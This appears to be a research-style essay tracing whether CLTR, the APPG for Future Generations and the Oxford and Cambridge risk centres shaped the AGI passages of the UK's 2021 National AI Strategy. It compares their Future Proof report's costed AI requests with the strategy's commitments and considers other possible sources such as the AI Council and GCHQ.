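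Before writing the paper, its authors would have put the chance of the change happening anyway at under 10%. They raised the estimate because success had come so easily that they suspected officials had already planned what they were recommending. The adjustment was sensible, and it shows that the percentages are judgements. They can't be tested against what Whitehall would have done without an APPG, and nobody outside the group assessed the claim.

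The figures depend heavily on what one counts. In the 2025 revision, weeatquince scored the risk review and the Lords committee together and put attribution at 50%, because other organisations, including CLTR, had worked to get the recommendations adopted. He left the counterfactual score at 67%. For a planned future generations commissioner in Scotland, he reduced attribution from 95% to 45%, since others had kept up the pressure after 2021. Neither figure for the risk review measures the group's share in the AGI passages, which were a different decision in a different document. The government's public risk register still omitted AI risk at the end of 2025, according to the same retrospective.

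### The October 2021 report and the AI strategy

Brian and Hilton published their report within weeks of the strategy and did not claim any part in the strategy. They claimed credit for two policy changes, the risk review and the Scottish plan. They also listed developments in which their role was slight or doubtful, including two that they dated to September 2021, the month of the strategy. They called their role in the first, a UN report on future generations, "negligible", and thought their role in the second, the government's consultation on a National Resilience Strategy, was probably small.

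They mentioned a UN report they had little to do with, so modesty is unlikely to explain why they left out the AI strategy. The main period of their report ended in June, and they may have thought AI policy was outside the group's remit or had no contact with the drafters. The omission makes it less likely that the group had a direct role, but the group could still have had an indirect one through Hilton, a contributing author of CLTR's *Future Proof*.

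A commenter from CSER made the broader claim beneath the report that the network of the APPG, CLTR and the university centres was "likely to have played a significant role" in the government's engagement with existential and global catastrophic risks. The commenter did not mention AI or offer any evidence. In 2025, weeatquince listed the group's main achievements as the Lords committee, the risk review, the Scottish plan and a foresight group in Ukraine's parliament.

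## What did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ask for?

Hilton worked on *Future Proof* for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther set up to advise policymakers on extreme risks. They first called it Alpenglow but had renamed it by spring 2021. CLTR's undated *About* web page gives its start as "five years ago", so it doesn't establish the year.

Both founders had worked in government. Mercer trained as a lawyer and helped to run a London public affairs consultancy, according to CSER's staff profile *Angus Mercer*. He then joined the Department for International Development, where he was head of external affairs and wrote speeches and policy advice in the Secretary of State's office. Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of Whitehall. They knew how departments make decisions,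 and they relied on academics for most of the technical content.

### Who paid for it

One of CLTR's main donors was Jaan Tallinn, who also helped to found CSER. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists him as the source of $1,013,000 in general support for CLTR, under the name "Alpenglow Group Limited". It was the third-largest grant of that round. Six advisers estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and the donors decided how much to rely on each adviser. The method favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the size of the grant is not evidence that all six agreed.

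In the same round, Tallinn was to give $171,000 to the parliamentary group for future generations, $145,000 to CSER and $478,000 to a collaboration with FHI. CLTR's grant was larger than these three combined.

A smaller grant of $100,000 came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), fund manager Michelle Hutchinson wrote that CLTR seemed to have connected well with researchers and policymakers but was only starting to see concrete results. She worried that research on the long-run future might not produce enough specific policy recommendations for CLTR to pass on. CLTR published nineteen policy recommendations two months after the fund paid the grant.

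Hutchinson also noted that CLTR had looked briefly at Britain's policies on global development and animal welfare, so its interests extended beyond catastrophes. In an online discussion of the grants, *EA Infrastructure Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), a commenter who appears to have been one of the fund's managers praised CLTR for making policymakers more likely to use effective altruist principles. CLTR has described the connection more mildly, naming "some of the ideas" of effective altruism as one of several inspirations, including private-sector risk management and civil service reform.

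### Linking academics to officials

Mercer and Dannreuther thought politicians and officials spent so much time on immediate problems that they neglected long-term ones. CLTR would give them what it later called "extra hands", meaning expert help that a busy department could use without having to look for it. The executive summary of its 2021 report, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), ends with an offer of this kind, inviting readers to meet the experts, discuss their proposals or arrange a policy workshop.

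The Integrated Review of March 2021 gave CLTR and its allies an opportunity to make their case. Ord, who became the report's first author, responded with a *Guardian* article that mentioned the review, *Covid-19 has shown humanity how close we are to the edge*. He argued that Britain could lead the response to future disasters and that governments needed to become more resilient to climate breakdown, AI and engineered pandemics.

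Ord and colleagues welcomed much of the Integrated Review, including its attention to unlikely threats with catastrophic effects and its promise of a national resilience strategy. But they complained that it barely mentioned laboratory accidents or biological weapons, while giving much more space to nuclear weapons, and that it was "surprisingly light on AI". The Integrated Review promised a new AI strategy, and they wrote that the next step was to set out how the government could account for extreme risks in that strategy and in a planned review of biosecurity. They called their report a "roadmap" for doing so.

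Ord and colleagues published their report on 2 June 2021, sixteen weeks before the National AI Strategy appeared. Mercer repeated its demand in the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, saying that the government must put resilience to extreme risks "at the very heart" of the AI strategy and two other coming policies. They were therefore openly trying to influence the document that became the National AI Strategy.

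### Who wrote *Future Proof*

Eleven people wrote the report. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther were the lead authors, and the other eight contributed chapters on their own subjects. Three of them wrote the chapter on AI:

- Jess Whittlestone was a senior research fellow in AI ethics and policy at CSER.
- Jade Leung was a governance and policy adviser at OpenAI, the American AI company, and sat on CLTR's board.
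- Markus Anderljung managed operations and policy engagement at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of FHI.

All of the eleven except Leung had a post or an affiliation at FHI or CSER, including Mercer and Dannreuther, who were research affiliates of CSER. So the experts CLTR offered to introduce to officials were largely the same people who had been giving evidence to Parliament and writing papers at the two universities.

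Much of the content came from there too. Hilton wrote the chapter on risk management, which cites the paper he and Baylon had published through CSER. The biosecurity chapter draws on an FHI proposal for a national institute. The plan for managing risk across government is the one Ord had sent to the Lords committee on risk, with a Chief Risk Officer in place of his Deputy National Security Adviser. The definition of "extreme risks" is also close to the one in CSER's *Written evidence (RSK0063)* to the same committee. CLTR's contribution was to select from this research, estimate the cost of much of it and aim it at decisions the government was about to make. Officials were preparing a Comprehensive Spending Review, which would set departments' budgets, and the authors asked for action within twelve months.

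They covered biosecurity and AI because they thought both received much less attention in policy circles than climate change and nuclear weapons. Each chapter rates the government's current attention to its subject. Green means that the risk is already an extensive focus of policy, amber that there is some but limited focus, and red that the government almost entirely neglects it. AI was rated amber, and biosecurity was rated between amber and red even after more than a year of the pandemic.

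Alongside the amber rating, Ord and colleagues praised the government for setting up the Office for AI, the AI Council and the data ethics body CDEI, and thought its record on AI governance showed "laudable proactivity". They complained that policymakers often discussed bias, transparency and accountability but spent very little on foreseeing and reducing "the full spectrum of risks that AI safety researchers are concerned about".

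### From deepfakes to human-level AI

The authors argue that AI already poses extreme risks, which they divide into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse means using AI unethically, for example by making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structural risks come from the effect of widespread AI on society, and the authors expect these mostly in the longer term. AI could entrench old patterns of discrimination, put many people out of work quickly, or concentrate power in a few companies and states.

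The examples are reasonable, but most of them, such as a car crash or a fake video, fall far short of the authors' definition of extreme risk. They define a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause significant loss of life or value across the world, and give the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide. They do say that the stakes rise as people put AI into vehicles, energy systems and other safety-critical equipment. But the only case in the chapter with an obvious route to a global catastrophe is the use of AI to control nuclear weapons, which they don't mention until the recommendations.

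Ord and colleagues discuss human-level AI in a short paragraph after the three categories. They cite a survey that asked "hundreds of scientists" when AI would reach general human-level intelligence, in which the median answer was 2040, and they see no reason why AI would stop at the human level. They say such technology would probably bring great benefits, but that a human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values" would also be an extreme risk. The strategy's drafters later called this danger non-aligned AGI, using "general" where Ord and colleagues wrote "human-level".

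They did not name or footnote the survey, although they footnoted many smaller points. An official checking the date could not have told from the report who the scientists were, how many had replied or how the question defined human-level intelligence. These details matter because respondents may have very different things in mind when they give a year. A median of 2040 also means about half of them expected human-level AI later than that, or not at all. The executive summary is more careful, describing "widespread debate and uncertainty" and saying that "some AI experts" saw a significant chance of human-level AI in the coming decades.

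The paragraph doesn't explain why a system with the wrong goals would be dangerous rather than merely useless. Haydn Belfield of CSER explains this more than twenty pages later, in his chapter on research funding. His short account of wrongly specified goals is much closer to the technical idea of alignment than anything in the AI chapter.

Human-level AI therefore takes up little of the report, but it is more prominent in the summary, the part that a minister or senior official was most likely to read. The summary's section on AI is only a few sentences long, and most of it is about human-level AI. It ends with the claim that the widespread use of present systems also poses extreme risk.

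### The requests on AI

The AI chapter makes five recommendations, and the research chapter has two more on AI. Hilton's chapter on risk management contains the eighth, which is for a regulator of military software.

| Request | Yearly cost | Systems it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research | £600,000 | Present and future |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million | Mainly present |
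| Keep AI out of nuclear command | None given | Present |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 | Present |
| Change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons | None given | Present |
| Set up a Defence Software Safety Authority | £5 million | Present |
| Provide free computing for AI safety and other socially beneficial work | £35 million | Present and future |
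| Spend more on AI safety research | None given | Future, and partly present |

None of the requests in the AI chapter is only about AGI, but progress tracking comes closest. Ord and colleagues wanted the government to be able to measure progress in AI, anticipate its effects and avoid reacting too late. They proposed either creating a new body at CDEI or the Alan Turing Institute or expanding CDEI's existing monitoring, with some of the money paying for outside research. They justified the request by the spread of AI applications through society and did not mention human-level AI. Still, a government that wanted warning of AGI would need something like this, though a government could also fund it for other reasons, even if it thought AGI impossible.

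Ord and colleagues modelled their request for technical experts on TechCongress, the American placement scheme that Ord had also recommended to the Lords. They wanted to place specialists in AI governance and ethics in Parliament and the civil service. They also wanted four bodies, including the Ministry of Defence and the business department, to have permanent technical staff who would check that AI systems were safe to use in policing, finance, defence and critical infrastructure. They suggested scholarships for civil servants to study AI, like those the Treasury offered in economics. The £1.5 million was probably for the placements alone, since Ord had earlier priced a similar scheme at £1.62 million. The permanent posts, scholarships and a fund for salaries would have cost extra.

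Three requests concerned the armed forces. Ord and colleagues asked the Ministry of Defence to work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems leaders use to control nuclear weapons, and then to make the promise. False alarms and near misses had already brought nuclear powers close to a launch several times, and they thought automation would make an accidental launch more likely without a comparable benefit. They also asked the government to rule out cyber operations against the nuclear command systems of countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to seek an international agreement on AI. The request to keep AI out of nuclear command concerned AI that already existed, because a system far below human level can give a false warning of attack. It was also the clearest case in which existing AI could contribute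 to an extreme risk.

Ord and colleagues wanted engineers to stress-test AI systems for weaknesses at every stage, from development until just before retirement. Friendly hackers would try to break in, and military exercises would include attempts to fool the AI. They also wanted bodies such as the defence AI agency, which the government had announced in November 2020, to reward staff for pointing out problems rather than playing them down. At £200,000 a year, this was the cheapest of the requests they priced. They did not explain how they reached that sum, which could hardly have paid for thorough testing of every military system.

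Ord and colleagues asked the Ministry of Defence to bring its definition of an autonomous system closer to other countries' so that it could discuss present weapons with them. The ministry defined such a system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without human oversight. They objected that this was "almost human-level intelligence", so no weapon under development anywhere would qualify. Britain could then say that it had no autonomous weapons while developing some that other governments would describe that way.

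The proposed Defence Software Safety Authority would have regulated defence systems that used AI, as existing agencies regulated explosives and military nuclear equipment. It would have cost £5 million a year, more than all the priced requests in the AI chapter combined.

### Computing power and alignment research

Belfield made the most expensive request in the report, for a pool of computing power worth about £35 million a year. Many recent advances in machine learning had depended on very large amounts of computing that universities, unlike companies, could not afford. Belfield argued that this had pushed research towards short-term aims. He proposed giving academics and charities free or subsidised access to the specialised chips used to train AI models.

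The money was only partly for alignment. It would also support medical research, work on cutting carbon emissions, open alternatives to commercial models, and independent checks on AI systems used by companies and governments. Belfield included fairness, privacy and accountability in AI safety research, along with technical robustness. A minister with no interest in AGI could have defended the scheme as help for British science. Belfield's own reasons included keeping the UK's scientific and economic lead, and he pointed out that the United States was considering a similar scheme.

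The annual requests with stated costs in *Future Proof* add up to roughly £53 million, almost two-thirds of it for computing. The total may count some of the AI work twice, because the report's £8.3 million for risk management matches the cost of Ord's earlier plan, which already included about £2.2 million for tracking AI and placing experts.

Of Belfield's requests, the one for more AI safety research concerns AGI most directly, though he put no cost on it. He named four subjects. Alignment research would look for ways to train very capable systems to pursue the goals people intend. Robustness research would make systems behave properly in situations unlike those in their training data. He thought robustness especially important because a failure might cause a system to learn the wrong objective. Interpretability research would help people inspect a model's inner workings and judge whether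 to trust it. Assurance research would look for ways to show that a system was safe enough to use where mistakes would be very costly, since traditional methods generally do not work on modern AI systems. All but alignment research would be useful for systems already in service. He suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, a research hub at Southampton, and the government's planned agency for high-risk science could fund or host the work.

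Ord and colleagues did not ask the government to announce that it took the risk of AGI seriously, or to set up a regulator of civilian AI like the one Hilton had sketched in 2019. They referred to the AI unit that Ord had proposed for the business department only by linking to his plan in a footnote. Their one example of a departmental risk unit was for the electrical grid. They may have thought officials would more readily accept small, practical measures that made sense whether or not AGI was likely, but the report gives no reason for these omissions.

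### The launch

Seven public figures, none of them a serving minister, endorsed the report on its opening pages. They included Martin Rees and the former defence secretary Des Browne, both members of the Lords committee on risk. Another endorser, the former Cabinet minister Oliver Letwin, said the report "should be required reading" for policymakers. Three days after publication, Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended it to leaders around the world in the same words.

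Axios took its headline from the risk management proposals, and the biosecurity chapter also attracted interest. The following week, the investor Matt Clifford interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and the FHI biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis for a podcast episode, also called *Future Proof*, that concentrated on biosecurity. None of the three people who wrote the AI chapter took part.

CLTR went on working with the two universities on the national resilience strategy. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer signed a joint paper, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, on behalf of FHI, CSER and CLTR. They repeated the proposal for annual meetings of chief risk officers from different countries but were more cautious about an international treaty on extreme risks. In *Future Proof*, CLTR had wanted Britain to start building an alliance for such a treaty. The joint paper suggested beginning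 with "light structures and processes" among UN members, which might lead to a treaty later.

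## How closely does the strategy match these requests?

Four of the eight requests on AI in *Future Proof* have a recognisable counterpart in the National AI Strategy. A fifth, for testing AI systems throughout their lifecycle, has a faint counterpart, and the other three, all about defence, have none. Where there is a counterpart, the government usually promised to study something that Ord and colleagues had asked it to build or pay for.

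| Request in *Future Proof* | Nearest counterpart in the strategy | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research | More precise and timely monitoring of AI; horizon scanning on AI safety | Close in aim, but no new body, measures or research grants |
| Bring technical experts into government | An evaluation of technical expertise in government; a study of regulators' AI skills | Partial: no placement scheme, posts or scholarships |
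| Provide free computing for AI safety and other socially beneficial work | A review of the country's computing needs; an evaluation of "the value of research infrastructure" | Partial: the review is mainly about innovation and business use |
| Spend more on AI safety research | A national research programme whose work on AI theory "will support safety" | Weak: no money for safety and no mention of alignment research |
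| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | A roadmap for independent checks on AI systems, and technical standards | Faint: nothing on testing defence systems |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | None | None |
| Change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons | None | None |
| Set up a Defence Software Safety Authority | None | None |

The strategy includes none of the sums in *Future Proof*, whose five costed AI requests came to £42.3 million a year. Most of the strategy's figures are for money the government had already committed, such as £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service. The absence of the *Future Proof* sums is only weak evidence that officials disagreed, because Ord and colleagues had proposed them for the Comprehensive Spending Review, which ministers had yet to settle.

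### The closest matches

Progress tracking is the best match. Ord and colleagues warned in *Future Proof* that Britain would take an "overly reactive approach" if it could not monitor AI for itself. The strategy's drafters promised to track progress because AI was developing quickly, which is much the same reason. But *Future Proof* also praised the government's existing "horizon-scanning and foresight capacity". Officials already did this kind of work, so they didn't need an outside group to suggest doing it for AI.

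Similar wording can make the strategy seem to match more of these requests than it does. Ord and colleagues wanted "metrics and mechanisms to assess progress in AI". In the strategy's closing chapter, the government promised to publish quantitative indicators and to "put mechanisms in place to monitor and assess progress", but it meant its own progress in carrying out the strategy.

Like Ord and colleagues, the drafters thought researchers were falling behind companies in computing, and they recognised a "growing compute gap". The government had its own reasons to look into this. An official report on large-scale computing had already suggested that Britain lagged behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had set up a task force on computing for AI.

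The strategy matches the requests on expertise and safety research less closely. Ord and colleagues thought technical expertise was "sorely lacking" across government, but the government promised only to evaluate that expertise. It was also studying regulators' AI skills with the Alan Turing Institute, which partly overlaps with the request for specialists at bodies such as the data protection regulator. The new research programme covered the mathematics behind AI and ways to make AI trustworthy. Some of this work might help with robustness or interpretability, two of the four subjects in *Future Proof*, but the strategy does not mention research on giving very capable systems the right goals.

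The strongest evidence of a connection is that three of these matches with *Future Proof* appear in two consecutive sentences of the second AGI passage, in the paragraph after the one on non-aligned AGI. The drafters wrote that the Office for AI would coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety and risks, with activities such as "evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure". In the next sentence they promised closer monitoring of AI progress. Research infrastructure is an odd thing to evaluate in a risk assessment, which suggests that somebody had pointed out that safety researchers need computers.

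The similarity may also have an ordinary explanation. "Research infrastructure" is a common term among research funders, and the government said its review of computing needs would feed into the public research funder's work on "Digital Research Infrastructure". A drafter looking for examples for the assessment might have picked work the Office for AI was already doing.

The gaps on defence fit either account. The government left military AI largely to the Ministry of Defence, which was due within three months to publish its own AI strategy and explain how it would use AI. Even a sympathetic official in the Office for AI could have done little about nuclear command. The strategy also praised the ministry's "rigorous codes of conduct and regulation", which doesn't suggest its drafters wanted a new regulator for the ministry's software.

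### Human-level AI and AGI

*Future Proof* does not use the terms "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". Ord and colleagues wrote about "human-level" AI that was "not aligned with human objectives and values". The strategy uses the phrases "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", "non-human-aligned systems" and "human-aligned direction".

The danger is the same, and someone could easily have turned "not aligned" into "non-aligned". But anyone who had read about AI safety could have written the phrase without seeing *Future Proof*. Researchers more often say "misaligned" or "unaligned", and Ord used "unaligned" in his evidence to the Lords. "Non-human-aligned" is even clumsier, since it could describe a system aligned with something that isn't human. The drafters probably put the idea into their own words rather than copying a specialist's text.

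Both texts use "extreme risks", CLTR's preferred term, but the strategy contrasts "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" with the "dual-use threats" of the present, whereas Ord and colleagues had argued that the AI of 2021 was already enough to create extreme risks. An official who had absorbed the AI chapter would probably not have kept the phrase for AGI alone. The strategy's lists of actions use "catastrophic risks", which had an official precedent in the Integrated Review's reference to threats with a low probability and a catastrophic impact.

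The two texts also treat forecasts differently. *Future Proof* cited a survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, then 19 years away. The strategy's first AGI passage opens with the complaint that the promises of AI had always remained "about 20 years away". The complaint may not have been aimed at the survey, but it applies to the survey's forecast. If the strategy drew on *Future Proof*, it rejected that forecast.

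The two texts have a looser resemblance in how they divide up the risks. The drafters wanted to protect the UK from "bad actors using AI" and from "unsafe future versions of the technology itself", a division much like the one between misuse and accidents in *Future Proof*. The division predates *Future Proof*, which cites an earlier article about accidents, misuse and structure on the website Lawfare that the drafters could also have read. No sentence in the AGI passages repeats one from *Future Proof*.

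### The sources for the AGI passages

The AGI passages have three notes, all in "The longer term". The strategy does not cite *Future Proof*, Ord's *The Precipice* or Bostrom's *Superintelligence* anywhere.

The first note cites *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review*, without naming its authors. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote it in reply to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had objected to news coverage of the long-term risks and blamed Bostrom's book for it.

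Etzioni asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had not asked anyone about a threat, but that Bostrom had, in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and still thought the risk was serious.

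Dafoe's byline gives only his Yale affiliation, but Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute announced the article as the work of one of its research associates. He later set up the institute's AI governance programme, where Markus Anderljung, a contributor to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, worked in 2021. The drafters were therefore relying partly on a researcher from one of the groups lobbying the government.

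They may not have known it. Anyone trying to convince a doubtful colleague could have found the article with a web search, since its title answers the colleague's question. Someone in close touch with Dafoe in 2021 would probably have picked something newer than a five-year-old reply to a magazine column.

The second note cites Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The drafters' claim that concern about AI safety is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field" therefore rests on one book by Russell and one article he co-wrote. They could have supported it better by naming Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky, whom Dafoe and Russell list in the article among those who had pointed to the risks.

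The drafters' argument is also closer to the article than to *Future Proof*. Dafoe and Russell said that the case for preparing did not depend on a date, and quoted Bostrom saying that his book did not claim that a breakthrough was imminent. The drafters likewise distrusted predictions but thought the government should take AGI seriously anyway. But they missed one of the article's main points, that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". One paragraph after citing Dafoe and Russell, they wrote of the time before any system "wakes up".

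The third note cites GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, which describes how the intelligence agency meant to use AI ethically. It came out on 25 February 2021, according to a Northumbria University web page, *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'*. Ord and colleagues cite it too, but only to welcome GCHQ's decision to commission work on ethics from the Alan Turing Institute. Anyone writing about AI policy that year was likely to know this prominent official paper, so the shared citation is very weak evidence of a connection.

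GCHQ is an unlikely authority for taking AGI seriously, because it wrote that engineers would "certainly not" be building computers that could truly replace people in the foreseeable future, and that computers with general intelligence were "firmly the stuff of science fiction". The strategy cites GCHQ in a note to the words "peaceful, human-aligned direction", and GCHQ's plans for building its values into software fit that phrase if it is read very loosely. The note may also have reassured other departments that a security agency had already written about the subject.

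Parts of the AGI passages have closer parallels in GCHQ's paper than in *Future Proof*. GCHQ mentioned science fiction and described the "AI winter" of the 1970s and 1980s, when funding dried up after exaggerated predictions. It also called AI a "critical issue for our national security", much as the drafters called it a "top-level security issue". The drafters had certainly seen GCHQ's paper, but these parallels don't prove that they borrowed from it. Parallels are easy to find, even with a paper that treated AGI as fiction.

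### What the similarities can prove

*Future Proof* was published in June 2021, less than four months before the strategy. That left enough time to add a few paragraphs to a draft, but *Future Proof* can't be the reason the strategy exists, because the government had already promised one.

Ord and colleagues also wrote *Future Proof* with the coming strategy in mind, and people who want a government to accept their requests tend to ask for things it is already close to doing. For example, they suggested expanding the AI monitoring that the data ethics body CDEI already did. Some of the resemblance may therefore exist because Whitehall's plans shaped the report. The groups could also have advised the strategy's drafters in conversation before June, in which case the groups would have influenced the strategy without the report doing so.

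A match between two texts is evidence of influence only if it is more likely with influence than without it. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that, before comparing the texts, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the groups persuaded the drafting team to take long-term AI risk seriously. If they didn't, there is a 50% chance that the team took it seriously anyway, because its members had read Russell's book or talked to worried colleagues. A team that takes the risk seriously has a 90% chance of making any particular promise, such as to monitor AI progress, compared with 10% for a team that doesn't.

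If the groups had influence, there is a 90% chance that the strategy would promise to monitor progress. If they did not, the chance is 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. The promise is 1.8 times as likely with influence as without it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the reader's estimate that the groups had influence should rise from 30% to 44%.

Now suppose there are four matching promises. They are not independent, because a team that takes the risk seriously will probably make all four, whoever persuaded it. With influence, the chance of all four is about 66% (0.9⁴). Without influence it is about 33%, since half of such teams take the risk seriously anyway. The four promises together are therefore only twice as likely with influence as without it. This raises the estimate to 46%, less than three percentage points above the estimate from one match.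 Applying the factor of 1.8 four times would give 82%, but that would be right only if the promises were independent.

The result changes a good deal if officials were unlikely to worry about AGI without the groups:

| Estimated chance of influence (illustrative) | Half of teams would worry anyway | One in ten would worry anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Before comparing the texts | 30% | 30% |
| After one match | 44% | 68% |
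| After four matches | 46% | 81% |
| After four matches, wrongly treated as independent | 82% | Over 99% |

The number of matches therefore matters less than how likely officials were to take AGI seriously on their own, which a comparison of the two texts can't establish. The example also overstates the evidence for influence, because it treats every match as complete when most of the real ones are partial.

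A shared unusual detail would be better evidence that the strategy drew on *Future Proof* than another shared general theme, which the government could have reached independently. None of *Future Proof*'s unusual terms or costs appears in the AGI passages, and neither does its 2040 survey. The closest match is the reference to research infrastructure, which the government's review of computing needs could explain.

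## Who else could have brought AGI into the draft?

Officials might have worried about AGI even without the lobbying groups, depending partly on who else was advising them. The AI Council had the closest formal connection to the strategy. The government's chief scientific adviser was planning better ways to spot important technologies early, the security agencies had their own interest in AI, and DeepMind was trying to build AGI. Some of the Prime Minister's advisers were also talking to people who worked on the most advanced systems. Or somebody in the Office for AI may have thought a ten-year strategy should mention AGI.

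### What the AI Council published

The AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, drew on more than 100 experts besides the Council's own members. Its sixteen recommendations cover research, skills, data and the adoption of AI. It doesn't mention AGI or the possibility that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal.

The closest it comes is a suggested "moonshot", an ambitious research programme to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI". The Council argued that such methods would speed up the use of AI in many sectors. Safety here means making products that businesses and the public will trust, which is very different from preventing the danger described in the AGI passages.

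The Council told the government to plan for "the next 10-50 years" and to be ready for disruption. An official who took the fifty years literally would have had to think about what AI might be able to do in 2071, and AGI is an obvious possibility. But the Council mentioned only ethics, security and social effects in connection with that period.

One paragraph of the Roadmap resembles the strategy's first AGI passage. The Council wrote that the history of AI had seen "waves of excessive hype followed by 'AI winters'", and the strategy's drafters began with much the same history. The Office for AI was the Council's secretariat and must have known the Roadmap well, so it is at least as likely a model as GCHQ's paper. But the Council went on to say that "this time things are different", because far more data and computing power had produced applications with hundreds of millions of users. The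 drafters treated the same history as a reason to distrust forecasts, and only then turned to AGI, so the Roadmap explains at most how their passage begins.

The Council would have been an odd body to propose a warning about AGI. The UK government's web page *AI Council* lists improving public understanding of AI and "tackling negative perceptions" as one of the Council's three main areas of focus. In the Roadmap the Council worried that people who knew too little about AI would be vulnerable to "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear". Its remit did include horizon scanning for new AI technologies, but its publications show little sign of this.

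### The survey

The Council's other main contribution was the survey of people who research, develop or use AI. According to the OECD's *AI Ecosystem Survey* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute ran it in June 2021 to inform the Office for AI's work on the strategy. The survey's questions followed the four themes of the Roadmap, so none of its sections was about long-term risk.

More than 400 people replied. Marc Warner, a Council member who ran the AI company Faculty, summarised the results in Faculty's *The UK has the chance to be a world leader* (2021). He reported that 88% thought the UK should try to lead on data governance for AI, 81% saw barriers to recruiting and keeping the best people, and more than three-quarters wanted more regulation to maintain public trust. Those who wanted more regulation could include people who wanted rules for AGI and people who wanted rules for recruitment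 software, so the figure doesn't show how many worried about AGI.

C2D3's *Contribute to 'AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey'*, a Cambridge data science centre's copy of the call for responses, described the survey as "one part" of a wider effort to gather information. According to the AI Council's minutes for March 2021, the head of the Office also asked members to keep collecting evidence for the strategy from their "extended networks". Advice collected this way would probably have left no public record, whether it came from a start-up founder or an alignment researcher.

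### Did any member worry about AGI?

Warner was publicly concerned about AGI by June 2023, when he told the BBC that systems meant to match or exceed people at essentially every task needed different rules from ordinary AI, and that governments might eventually have to ban algorithms above a certain complexity. He said no one could give a good scientific reason why such systems should be safe. The BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* also reported that he had signed a public warning that AI could lead to human extinction.

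In September 2021, twelve days before the strategy came out, he had written about safety differently. He called for "clear, practical AI safety technology", but he was thinking of privacy, bias and reliability. He argued that the government shouldn't regulate AI as a single technology, just as it shouldn't have one set of rules for steel in cars, beams and guns. He didn't mention AGI. He may already have been worried about it and thought an article on a survey was the wrong place to say so. Or he may have become worried in the intervening 21 months, as many people did after ChatGPT appeared.

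Warner attended the Council's meeting on 9 September 2021, when the Office for AI's deputy head for strategy presented the forthcoming document. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2021), members discussed its timing, its overall narrative, the Spending Review, and the need for AI to benefit every sector and region. The minutes don't mention AGI or long-term risk, but they are a summary. They don't attribute remarks on the strategy to individual members or show whether members had read the draft or only heard the presentation. The deputy head thanked members for the Roadmap and the survey. If the Council had also asked for the AGI passages, the presentation would have been a natural moment for the deputy head to say so.

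### The Office for AI's own initiative

The simplest explanation is that an official wrote about AGI without any outside request. The Office was responsible for the whole text, and the passages read like the work of an interested generalist, since an alignment specialist would probably not have written about a system that "wakes up".

The second AGI passage also contains much material that the Office already had. At the September meeting its head told the Council that the National Security and Investment Act would take effect on 4 January 2022, and asked members to spread the word. By then the Council had commented on the planned Defence AI Strategy. A year earlier, according to the AI Council's minutes for September 2020, officials had presented a method for assessing the risks of AI technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and had invited members to join a steering group. The investment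 act, the Ministry of Defence's plans and "dual-use threats" all appear in the AGI passages.

An official could therefore have written much of the surrounding text from the Office's own papers. Only the sentence on non-aligned AGI and the promise to study catastrophic risks have no obvious precedent there. This fits equally well with an official adding a personal concern to a list of existing work, or with an outsider or a minister's adviser supplying the concern and leaving officials to build a section around it.

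Six people from the Office attended the September meeting: Tim Cook, Dylan Evans, Iarla Kilbane-Dawe, Sana Khareghani, Nick Swanson and Geoffrey Thornton. None of them appears to have said publicly who proposed or wrote the passages. Civil servants rarely claim authorship of government documents, so their silence is weak evidence for any of the explanations.

An official may not have acted entirely alone. The drafters evidently expected readers to find AGI far-fetched, and a junior official who wanted to include it would have had to get it past managers and probably ministers in two departments. That would have been easier with support from somebody senior. Even an official who needed no persuading in 2021 must have learned about the problem somewhere, perhaps from Russell's book or a talk by one of the Oxford or Cambridge researchers.

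### Government scientists and the security agencies

The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, is the best candidate for the commitment on horizon scanning. According to the AI Council's minutes for May 2021, the chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, updated the Council on plans for a new horizon-scanning and policy capability covering science and technology. By September the government had also made him National Technology Adviser, with a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy to support a ministerial council. Whitehall was already setting up horizon scanning for technology in general, which largely explains the promise to do the same for AI safety.

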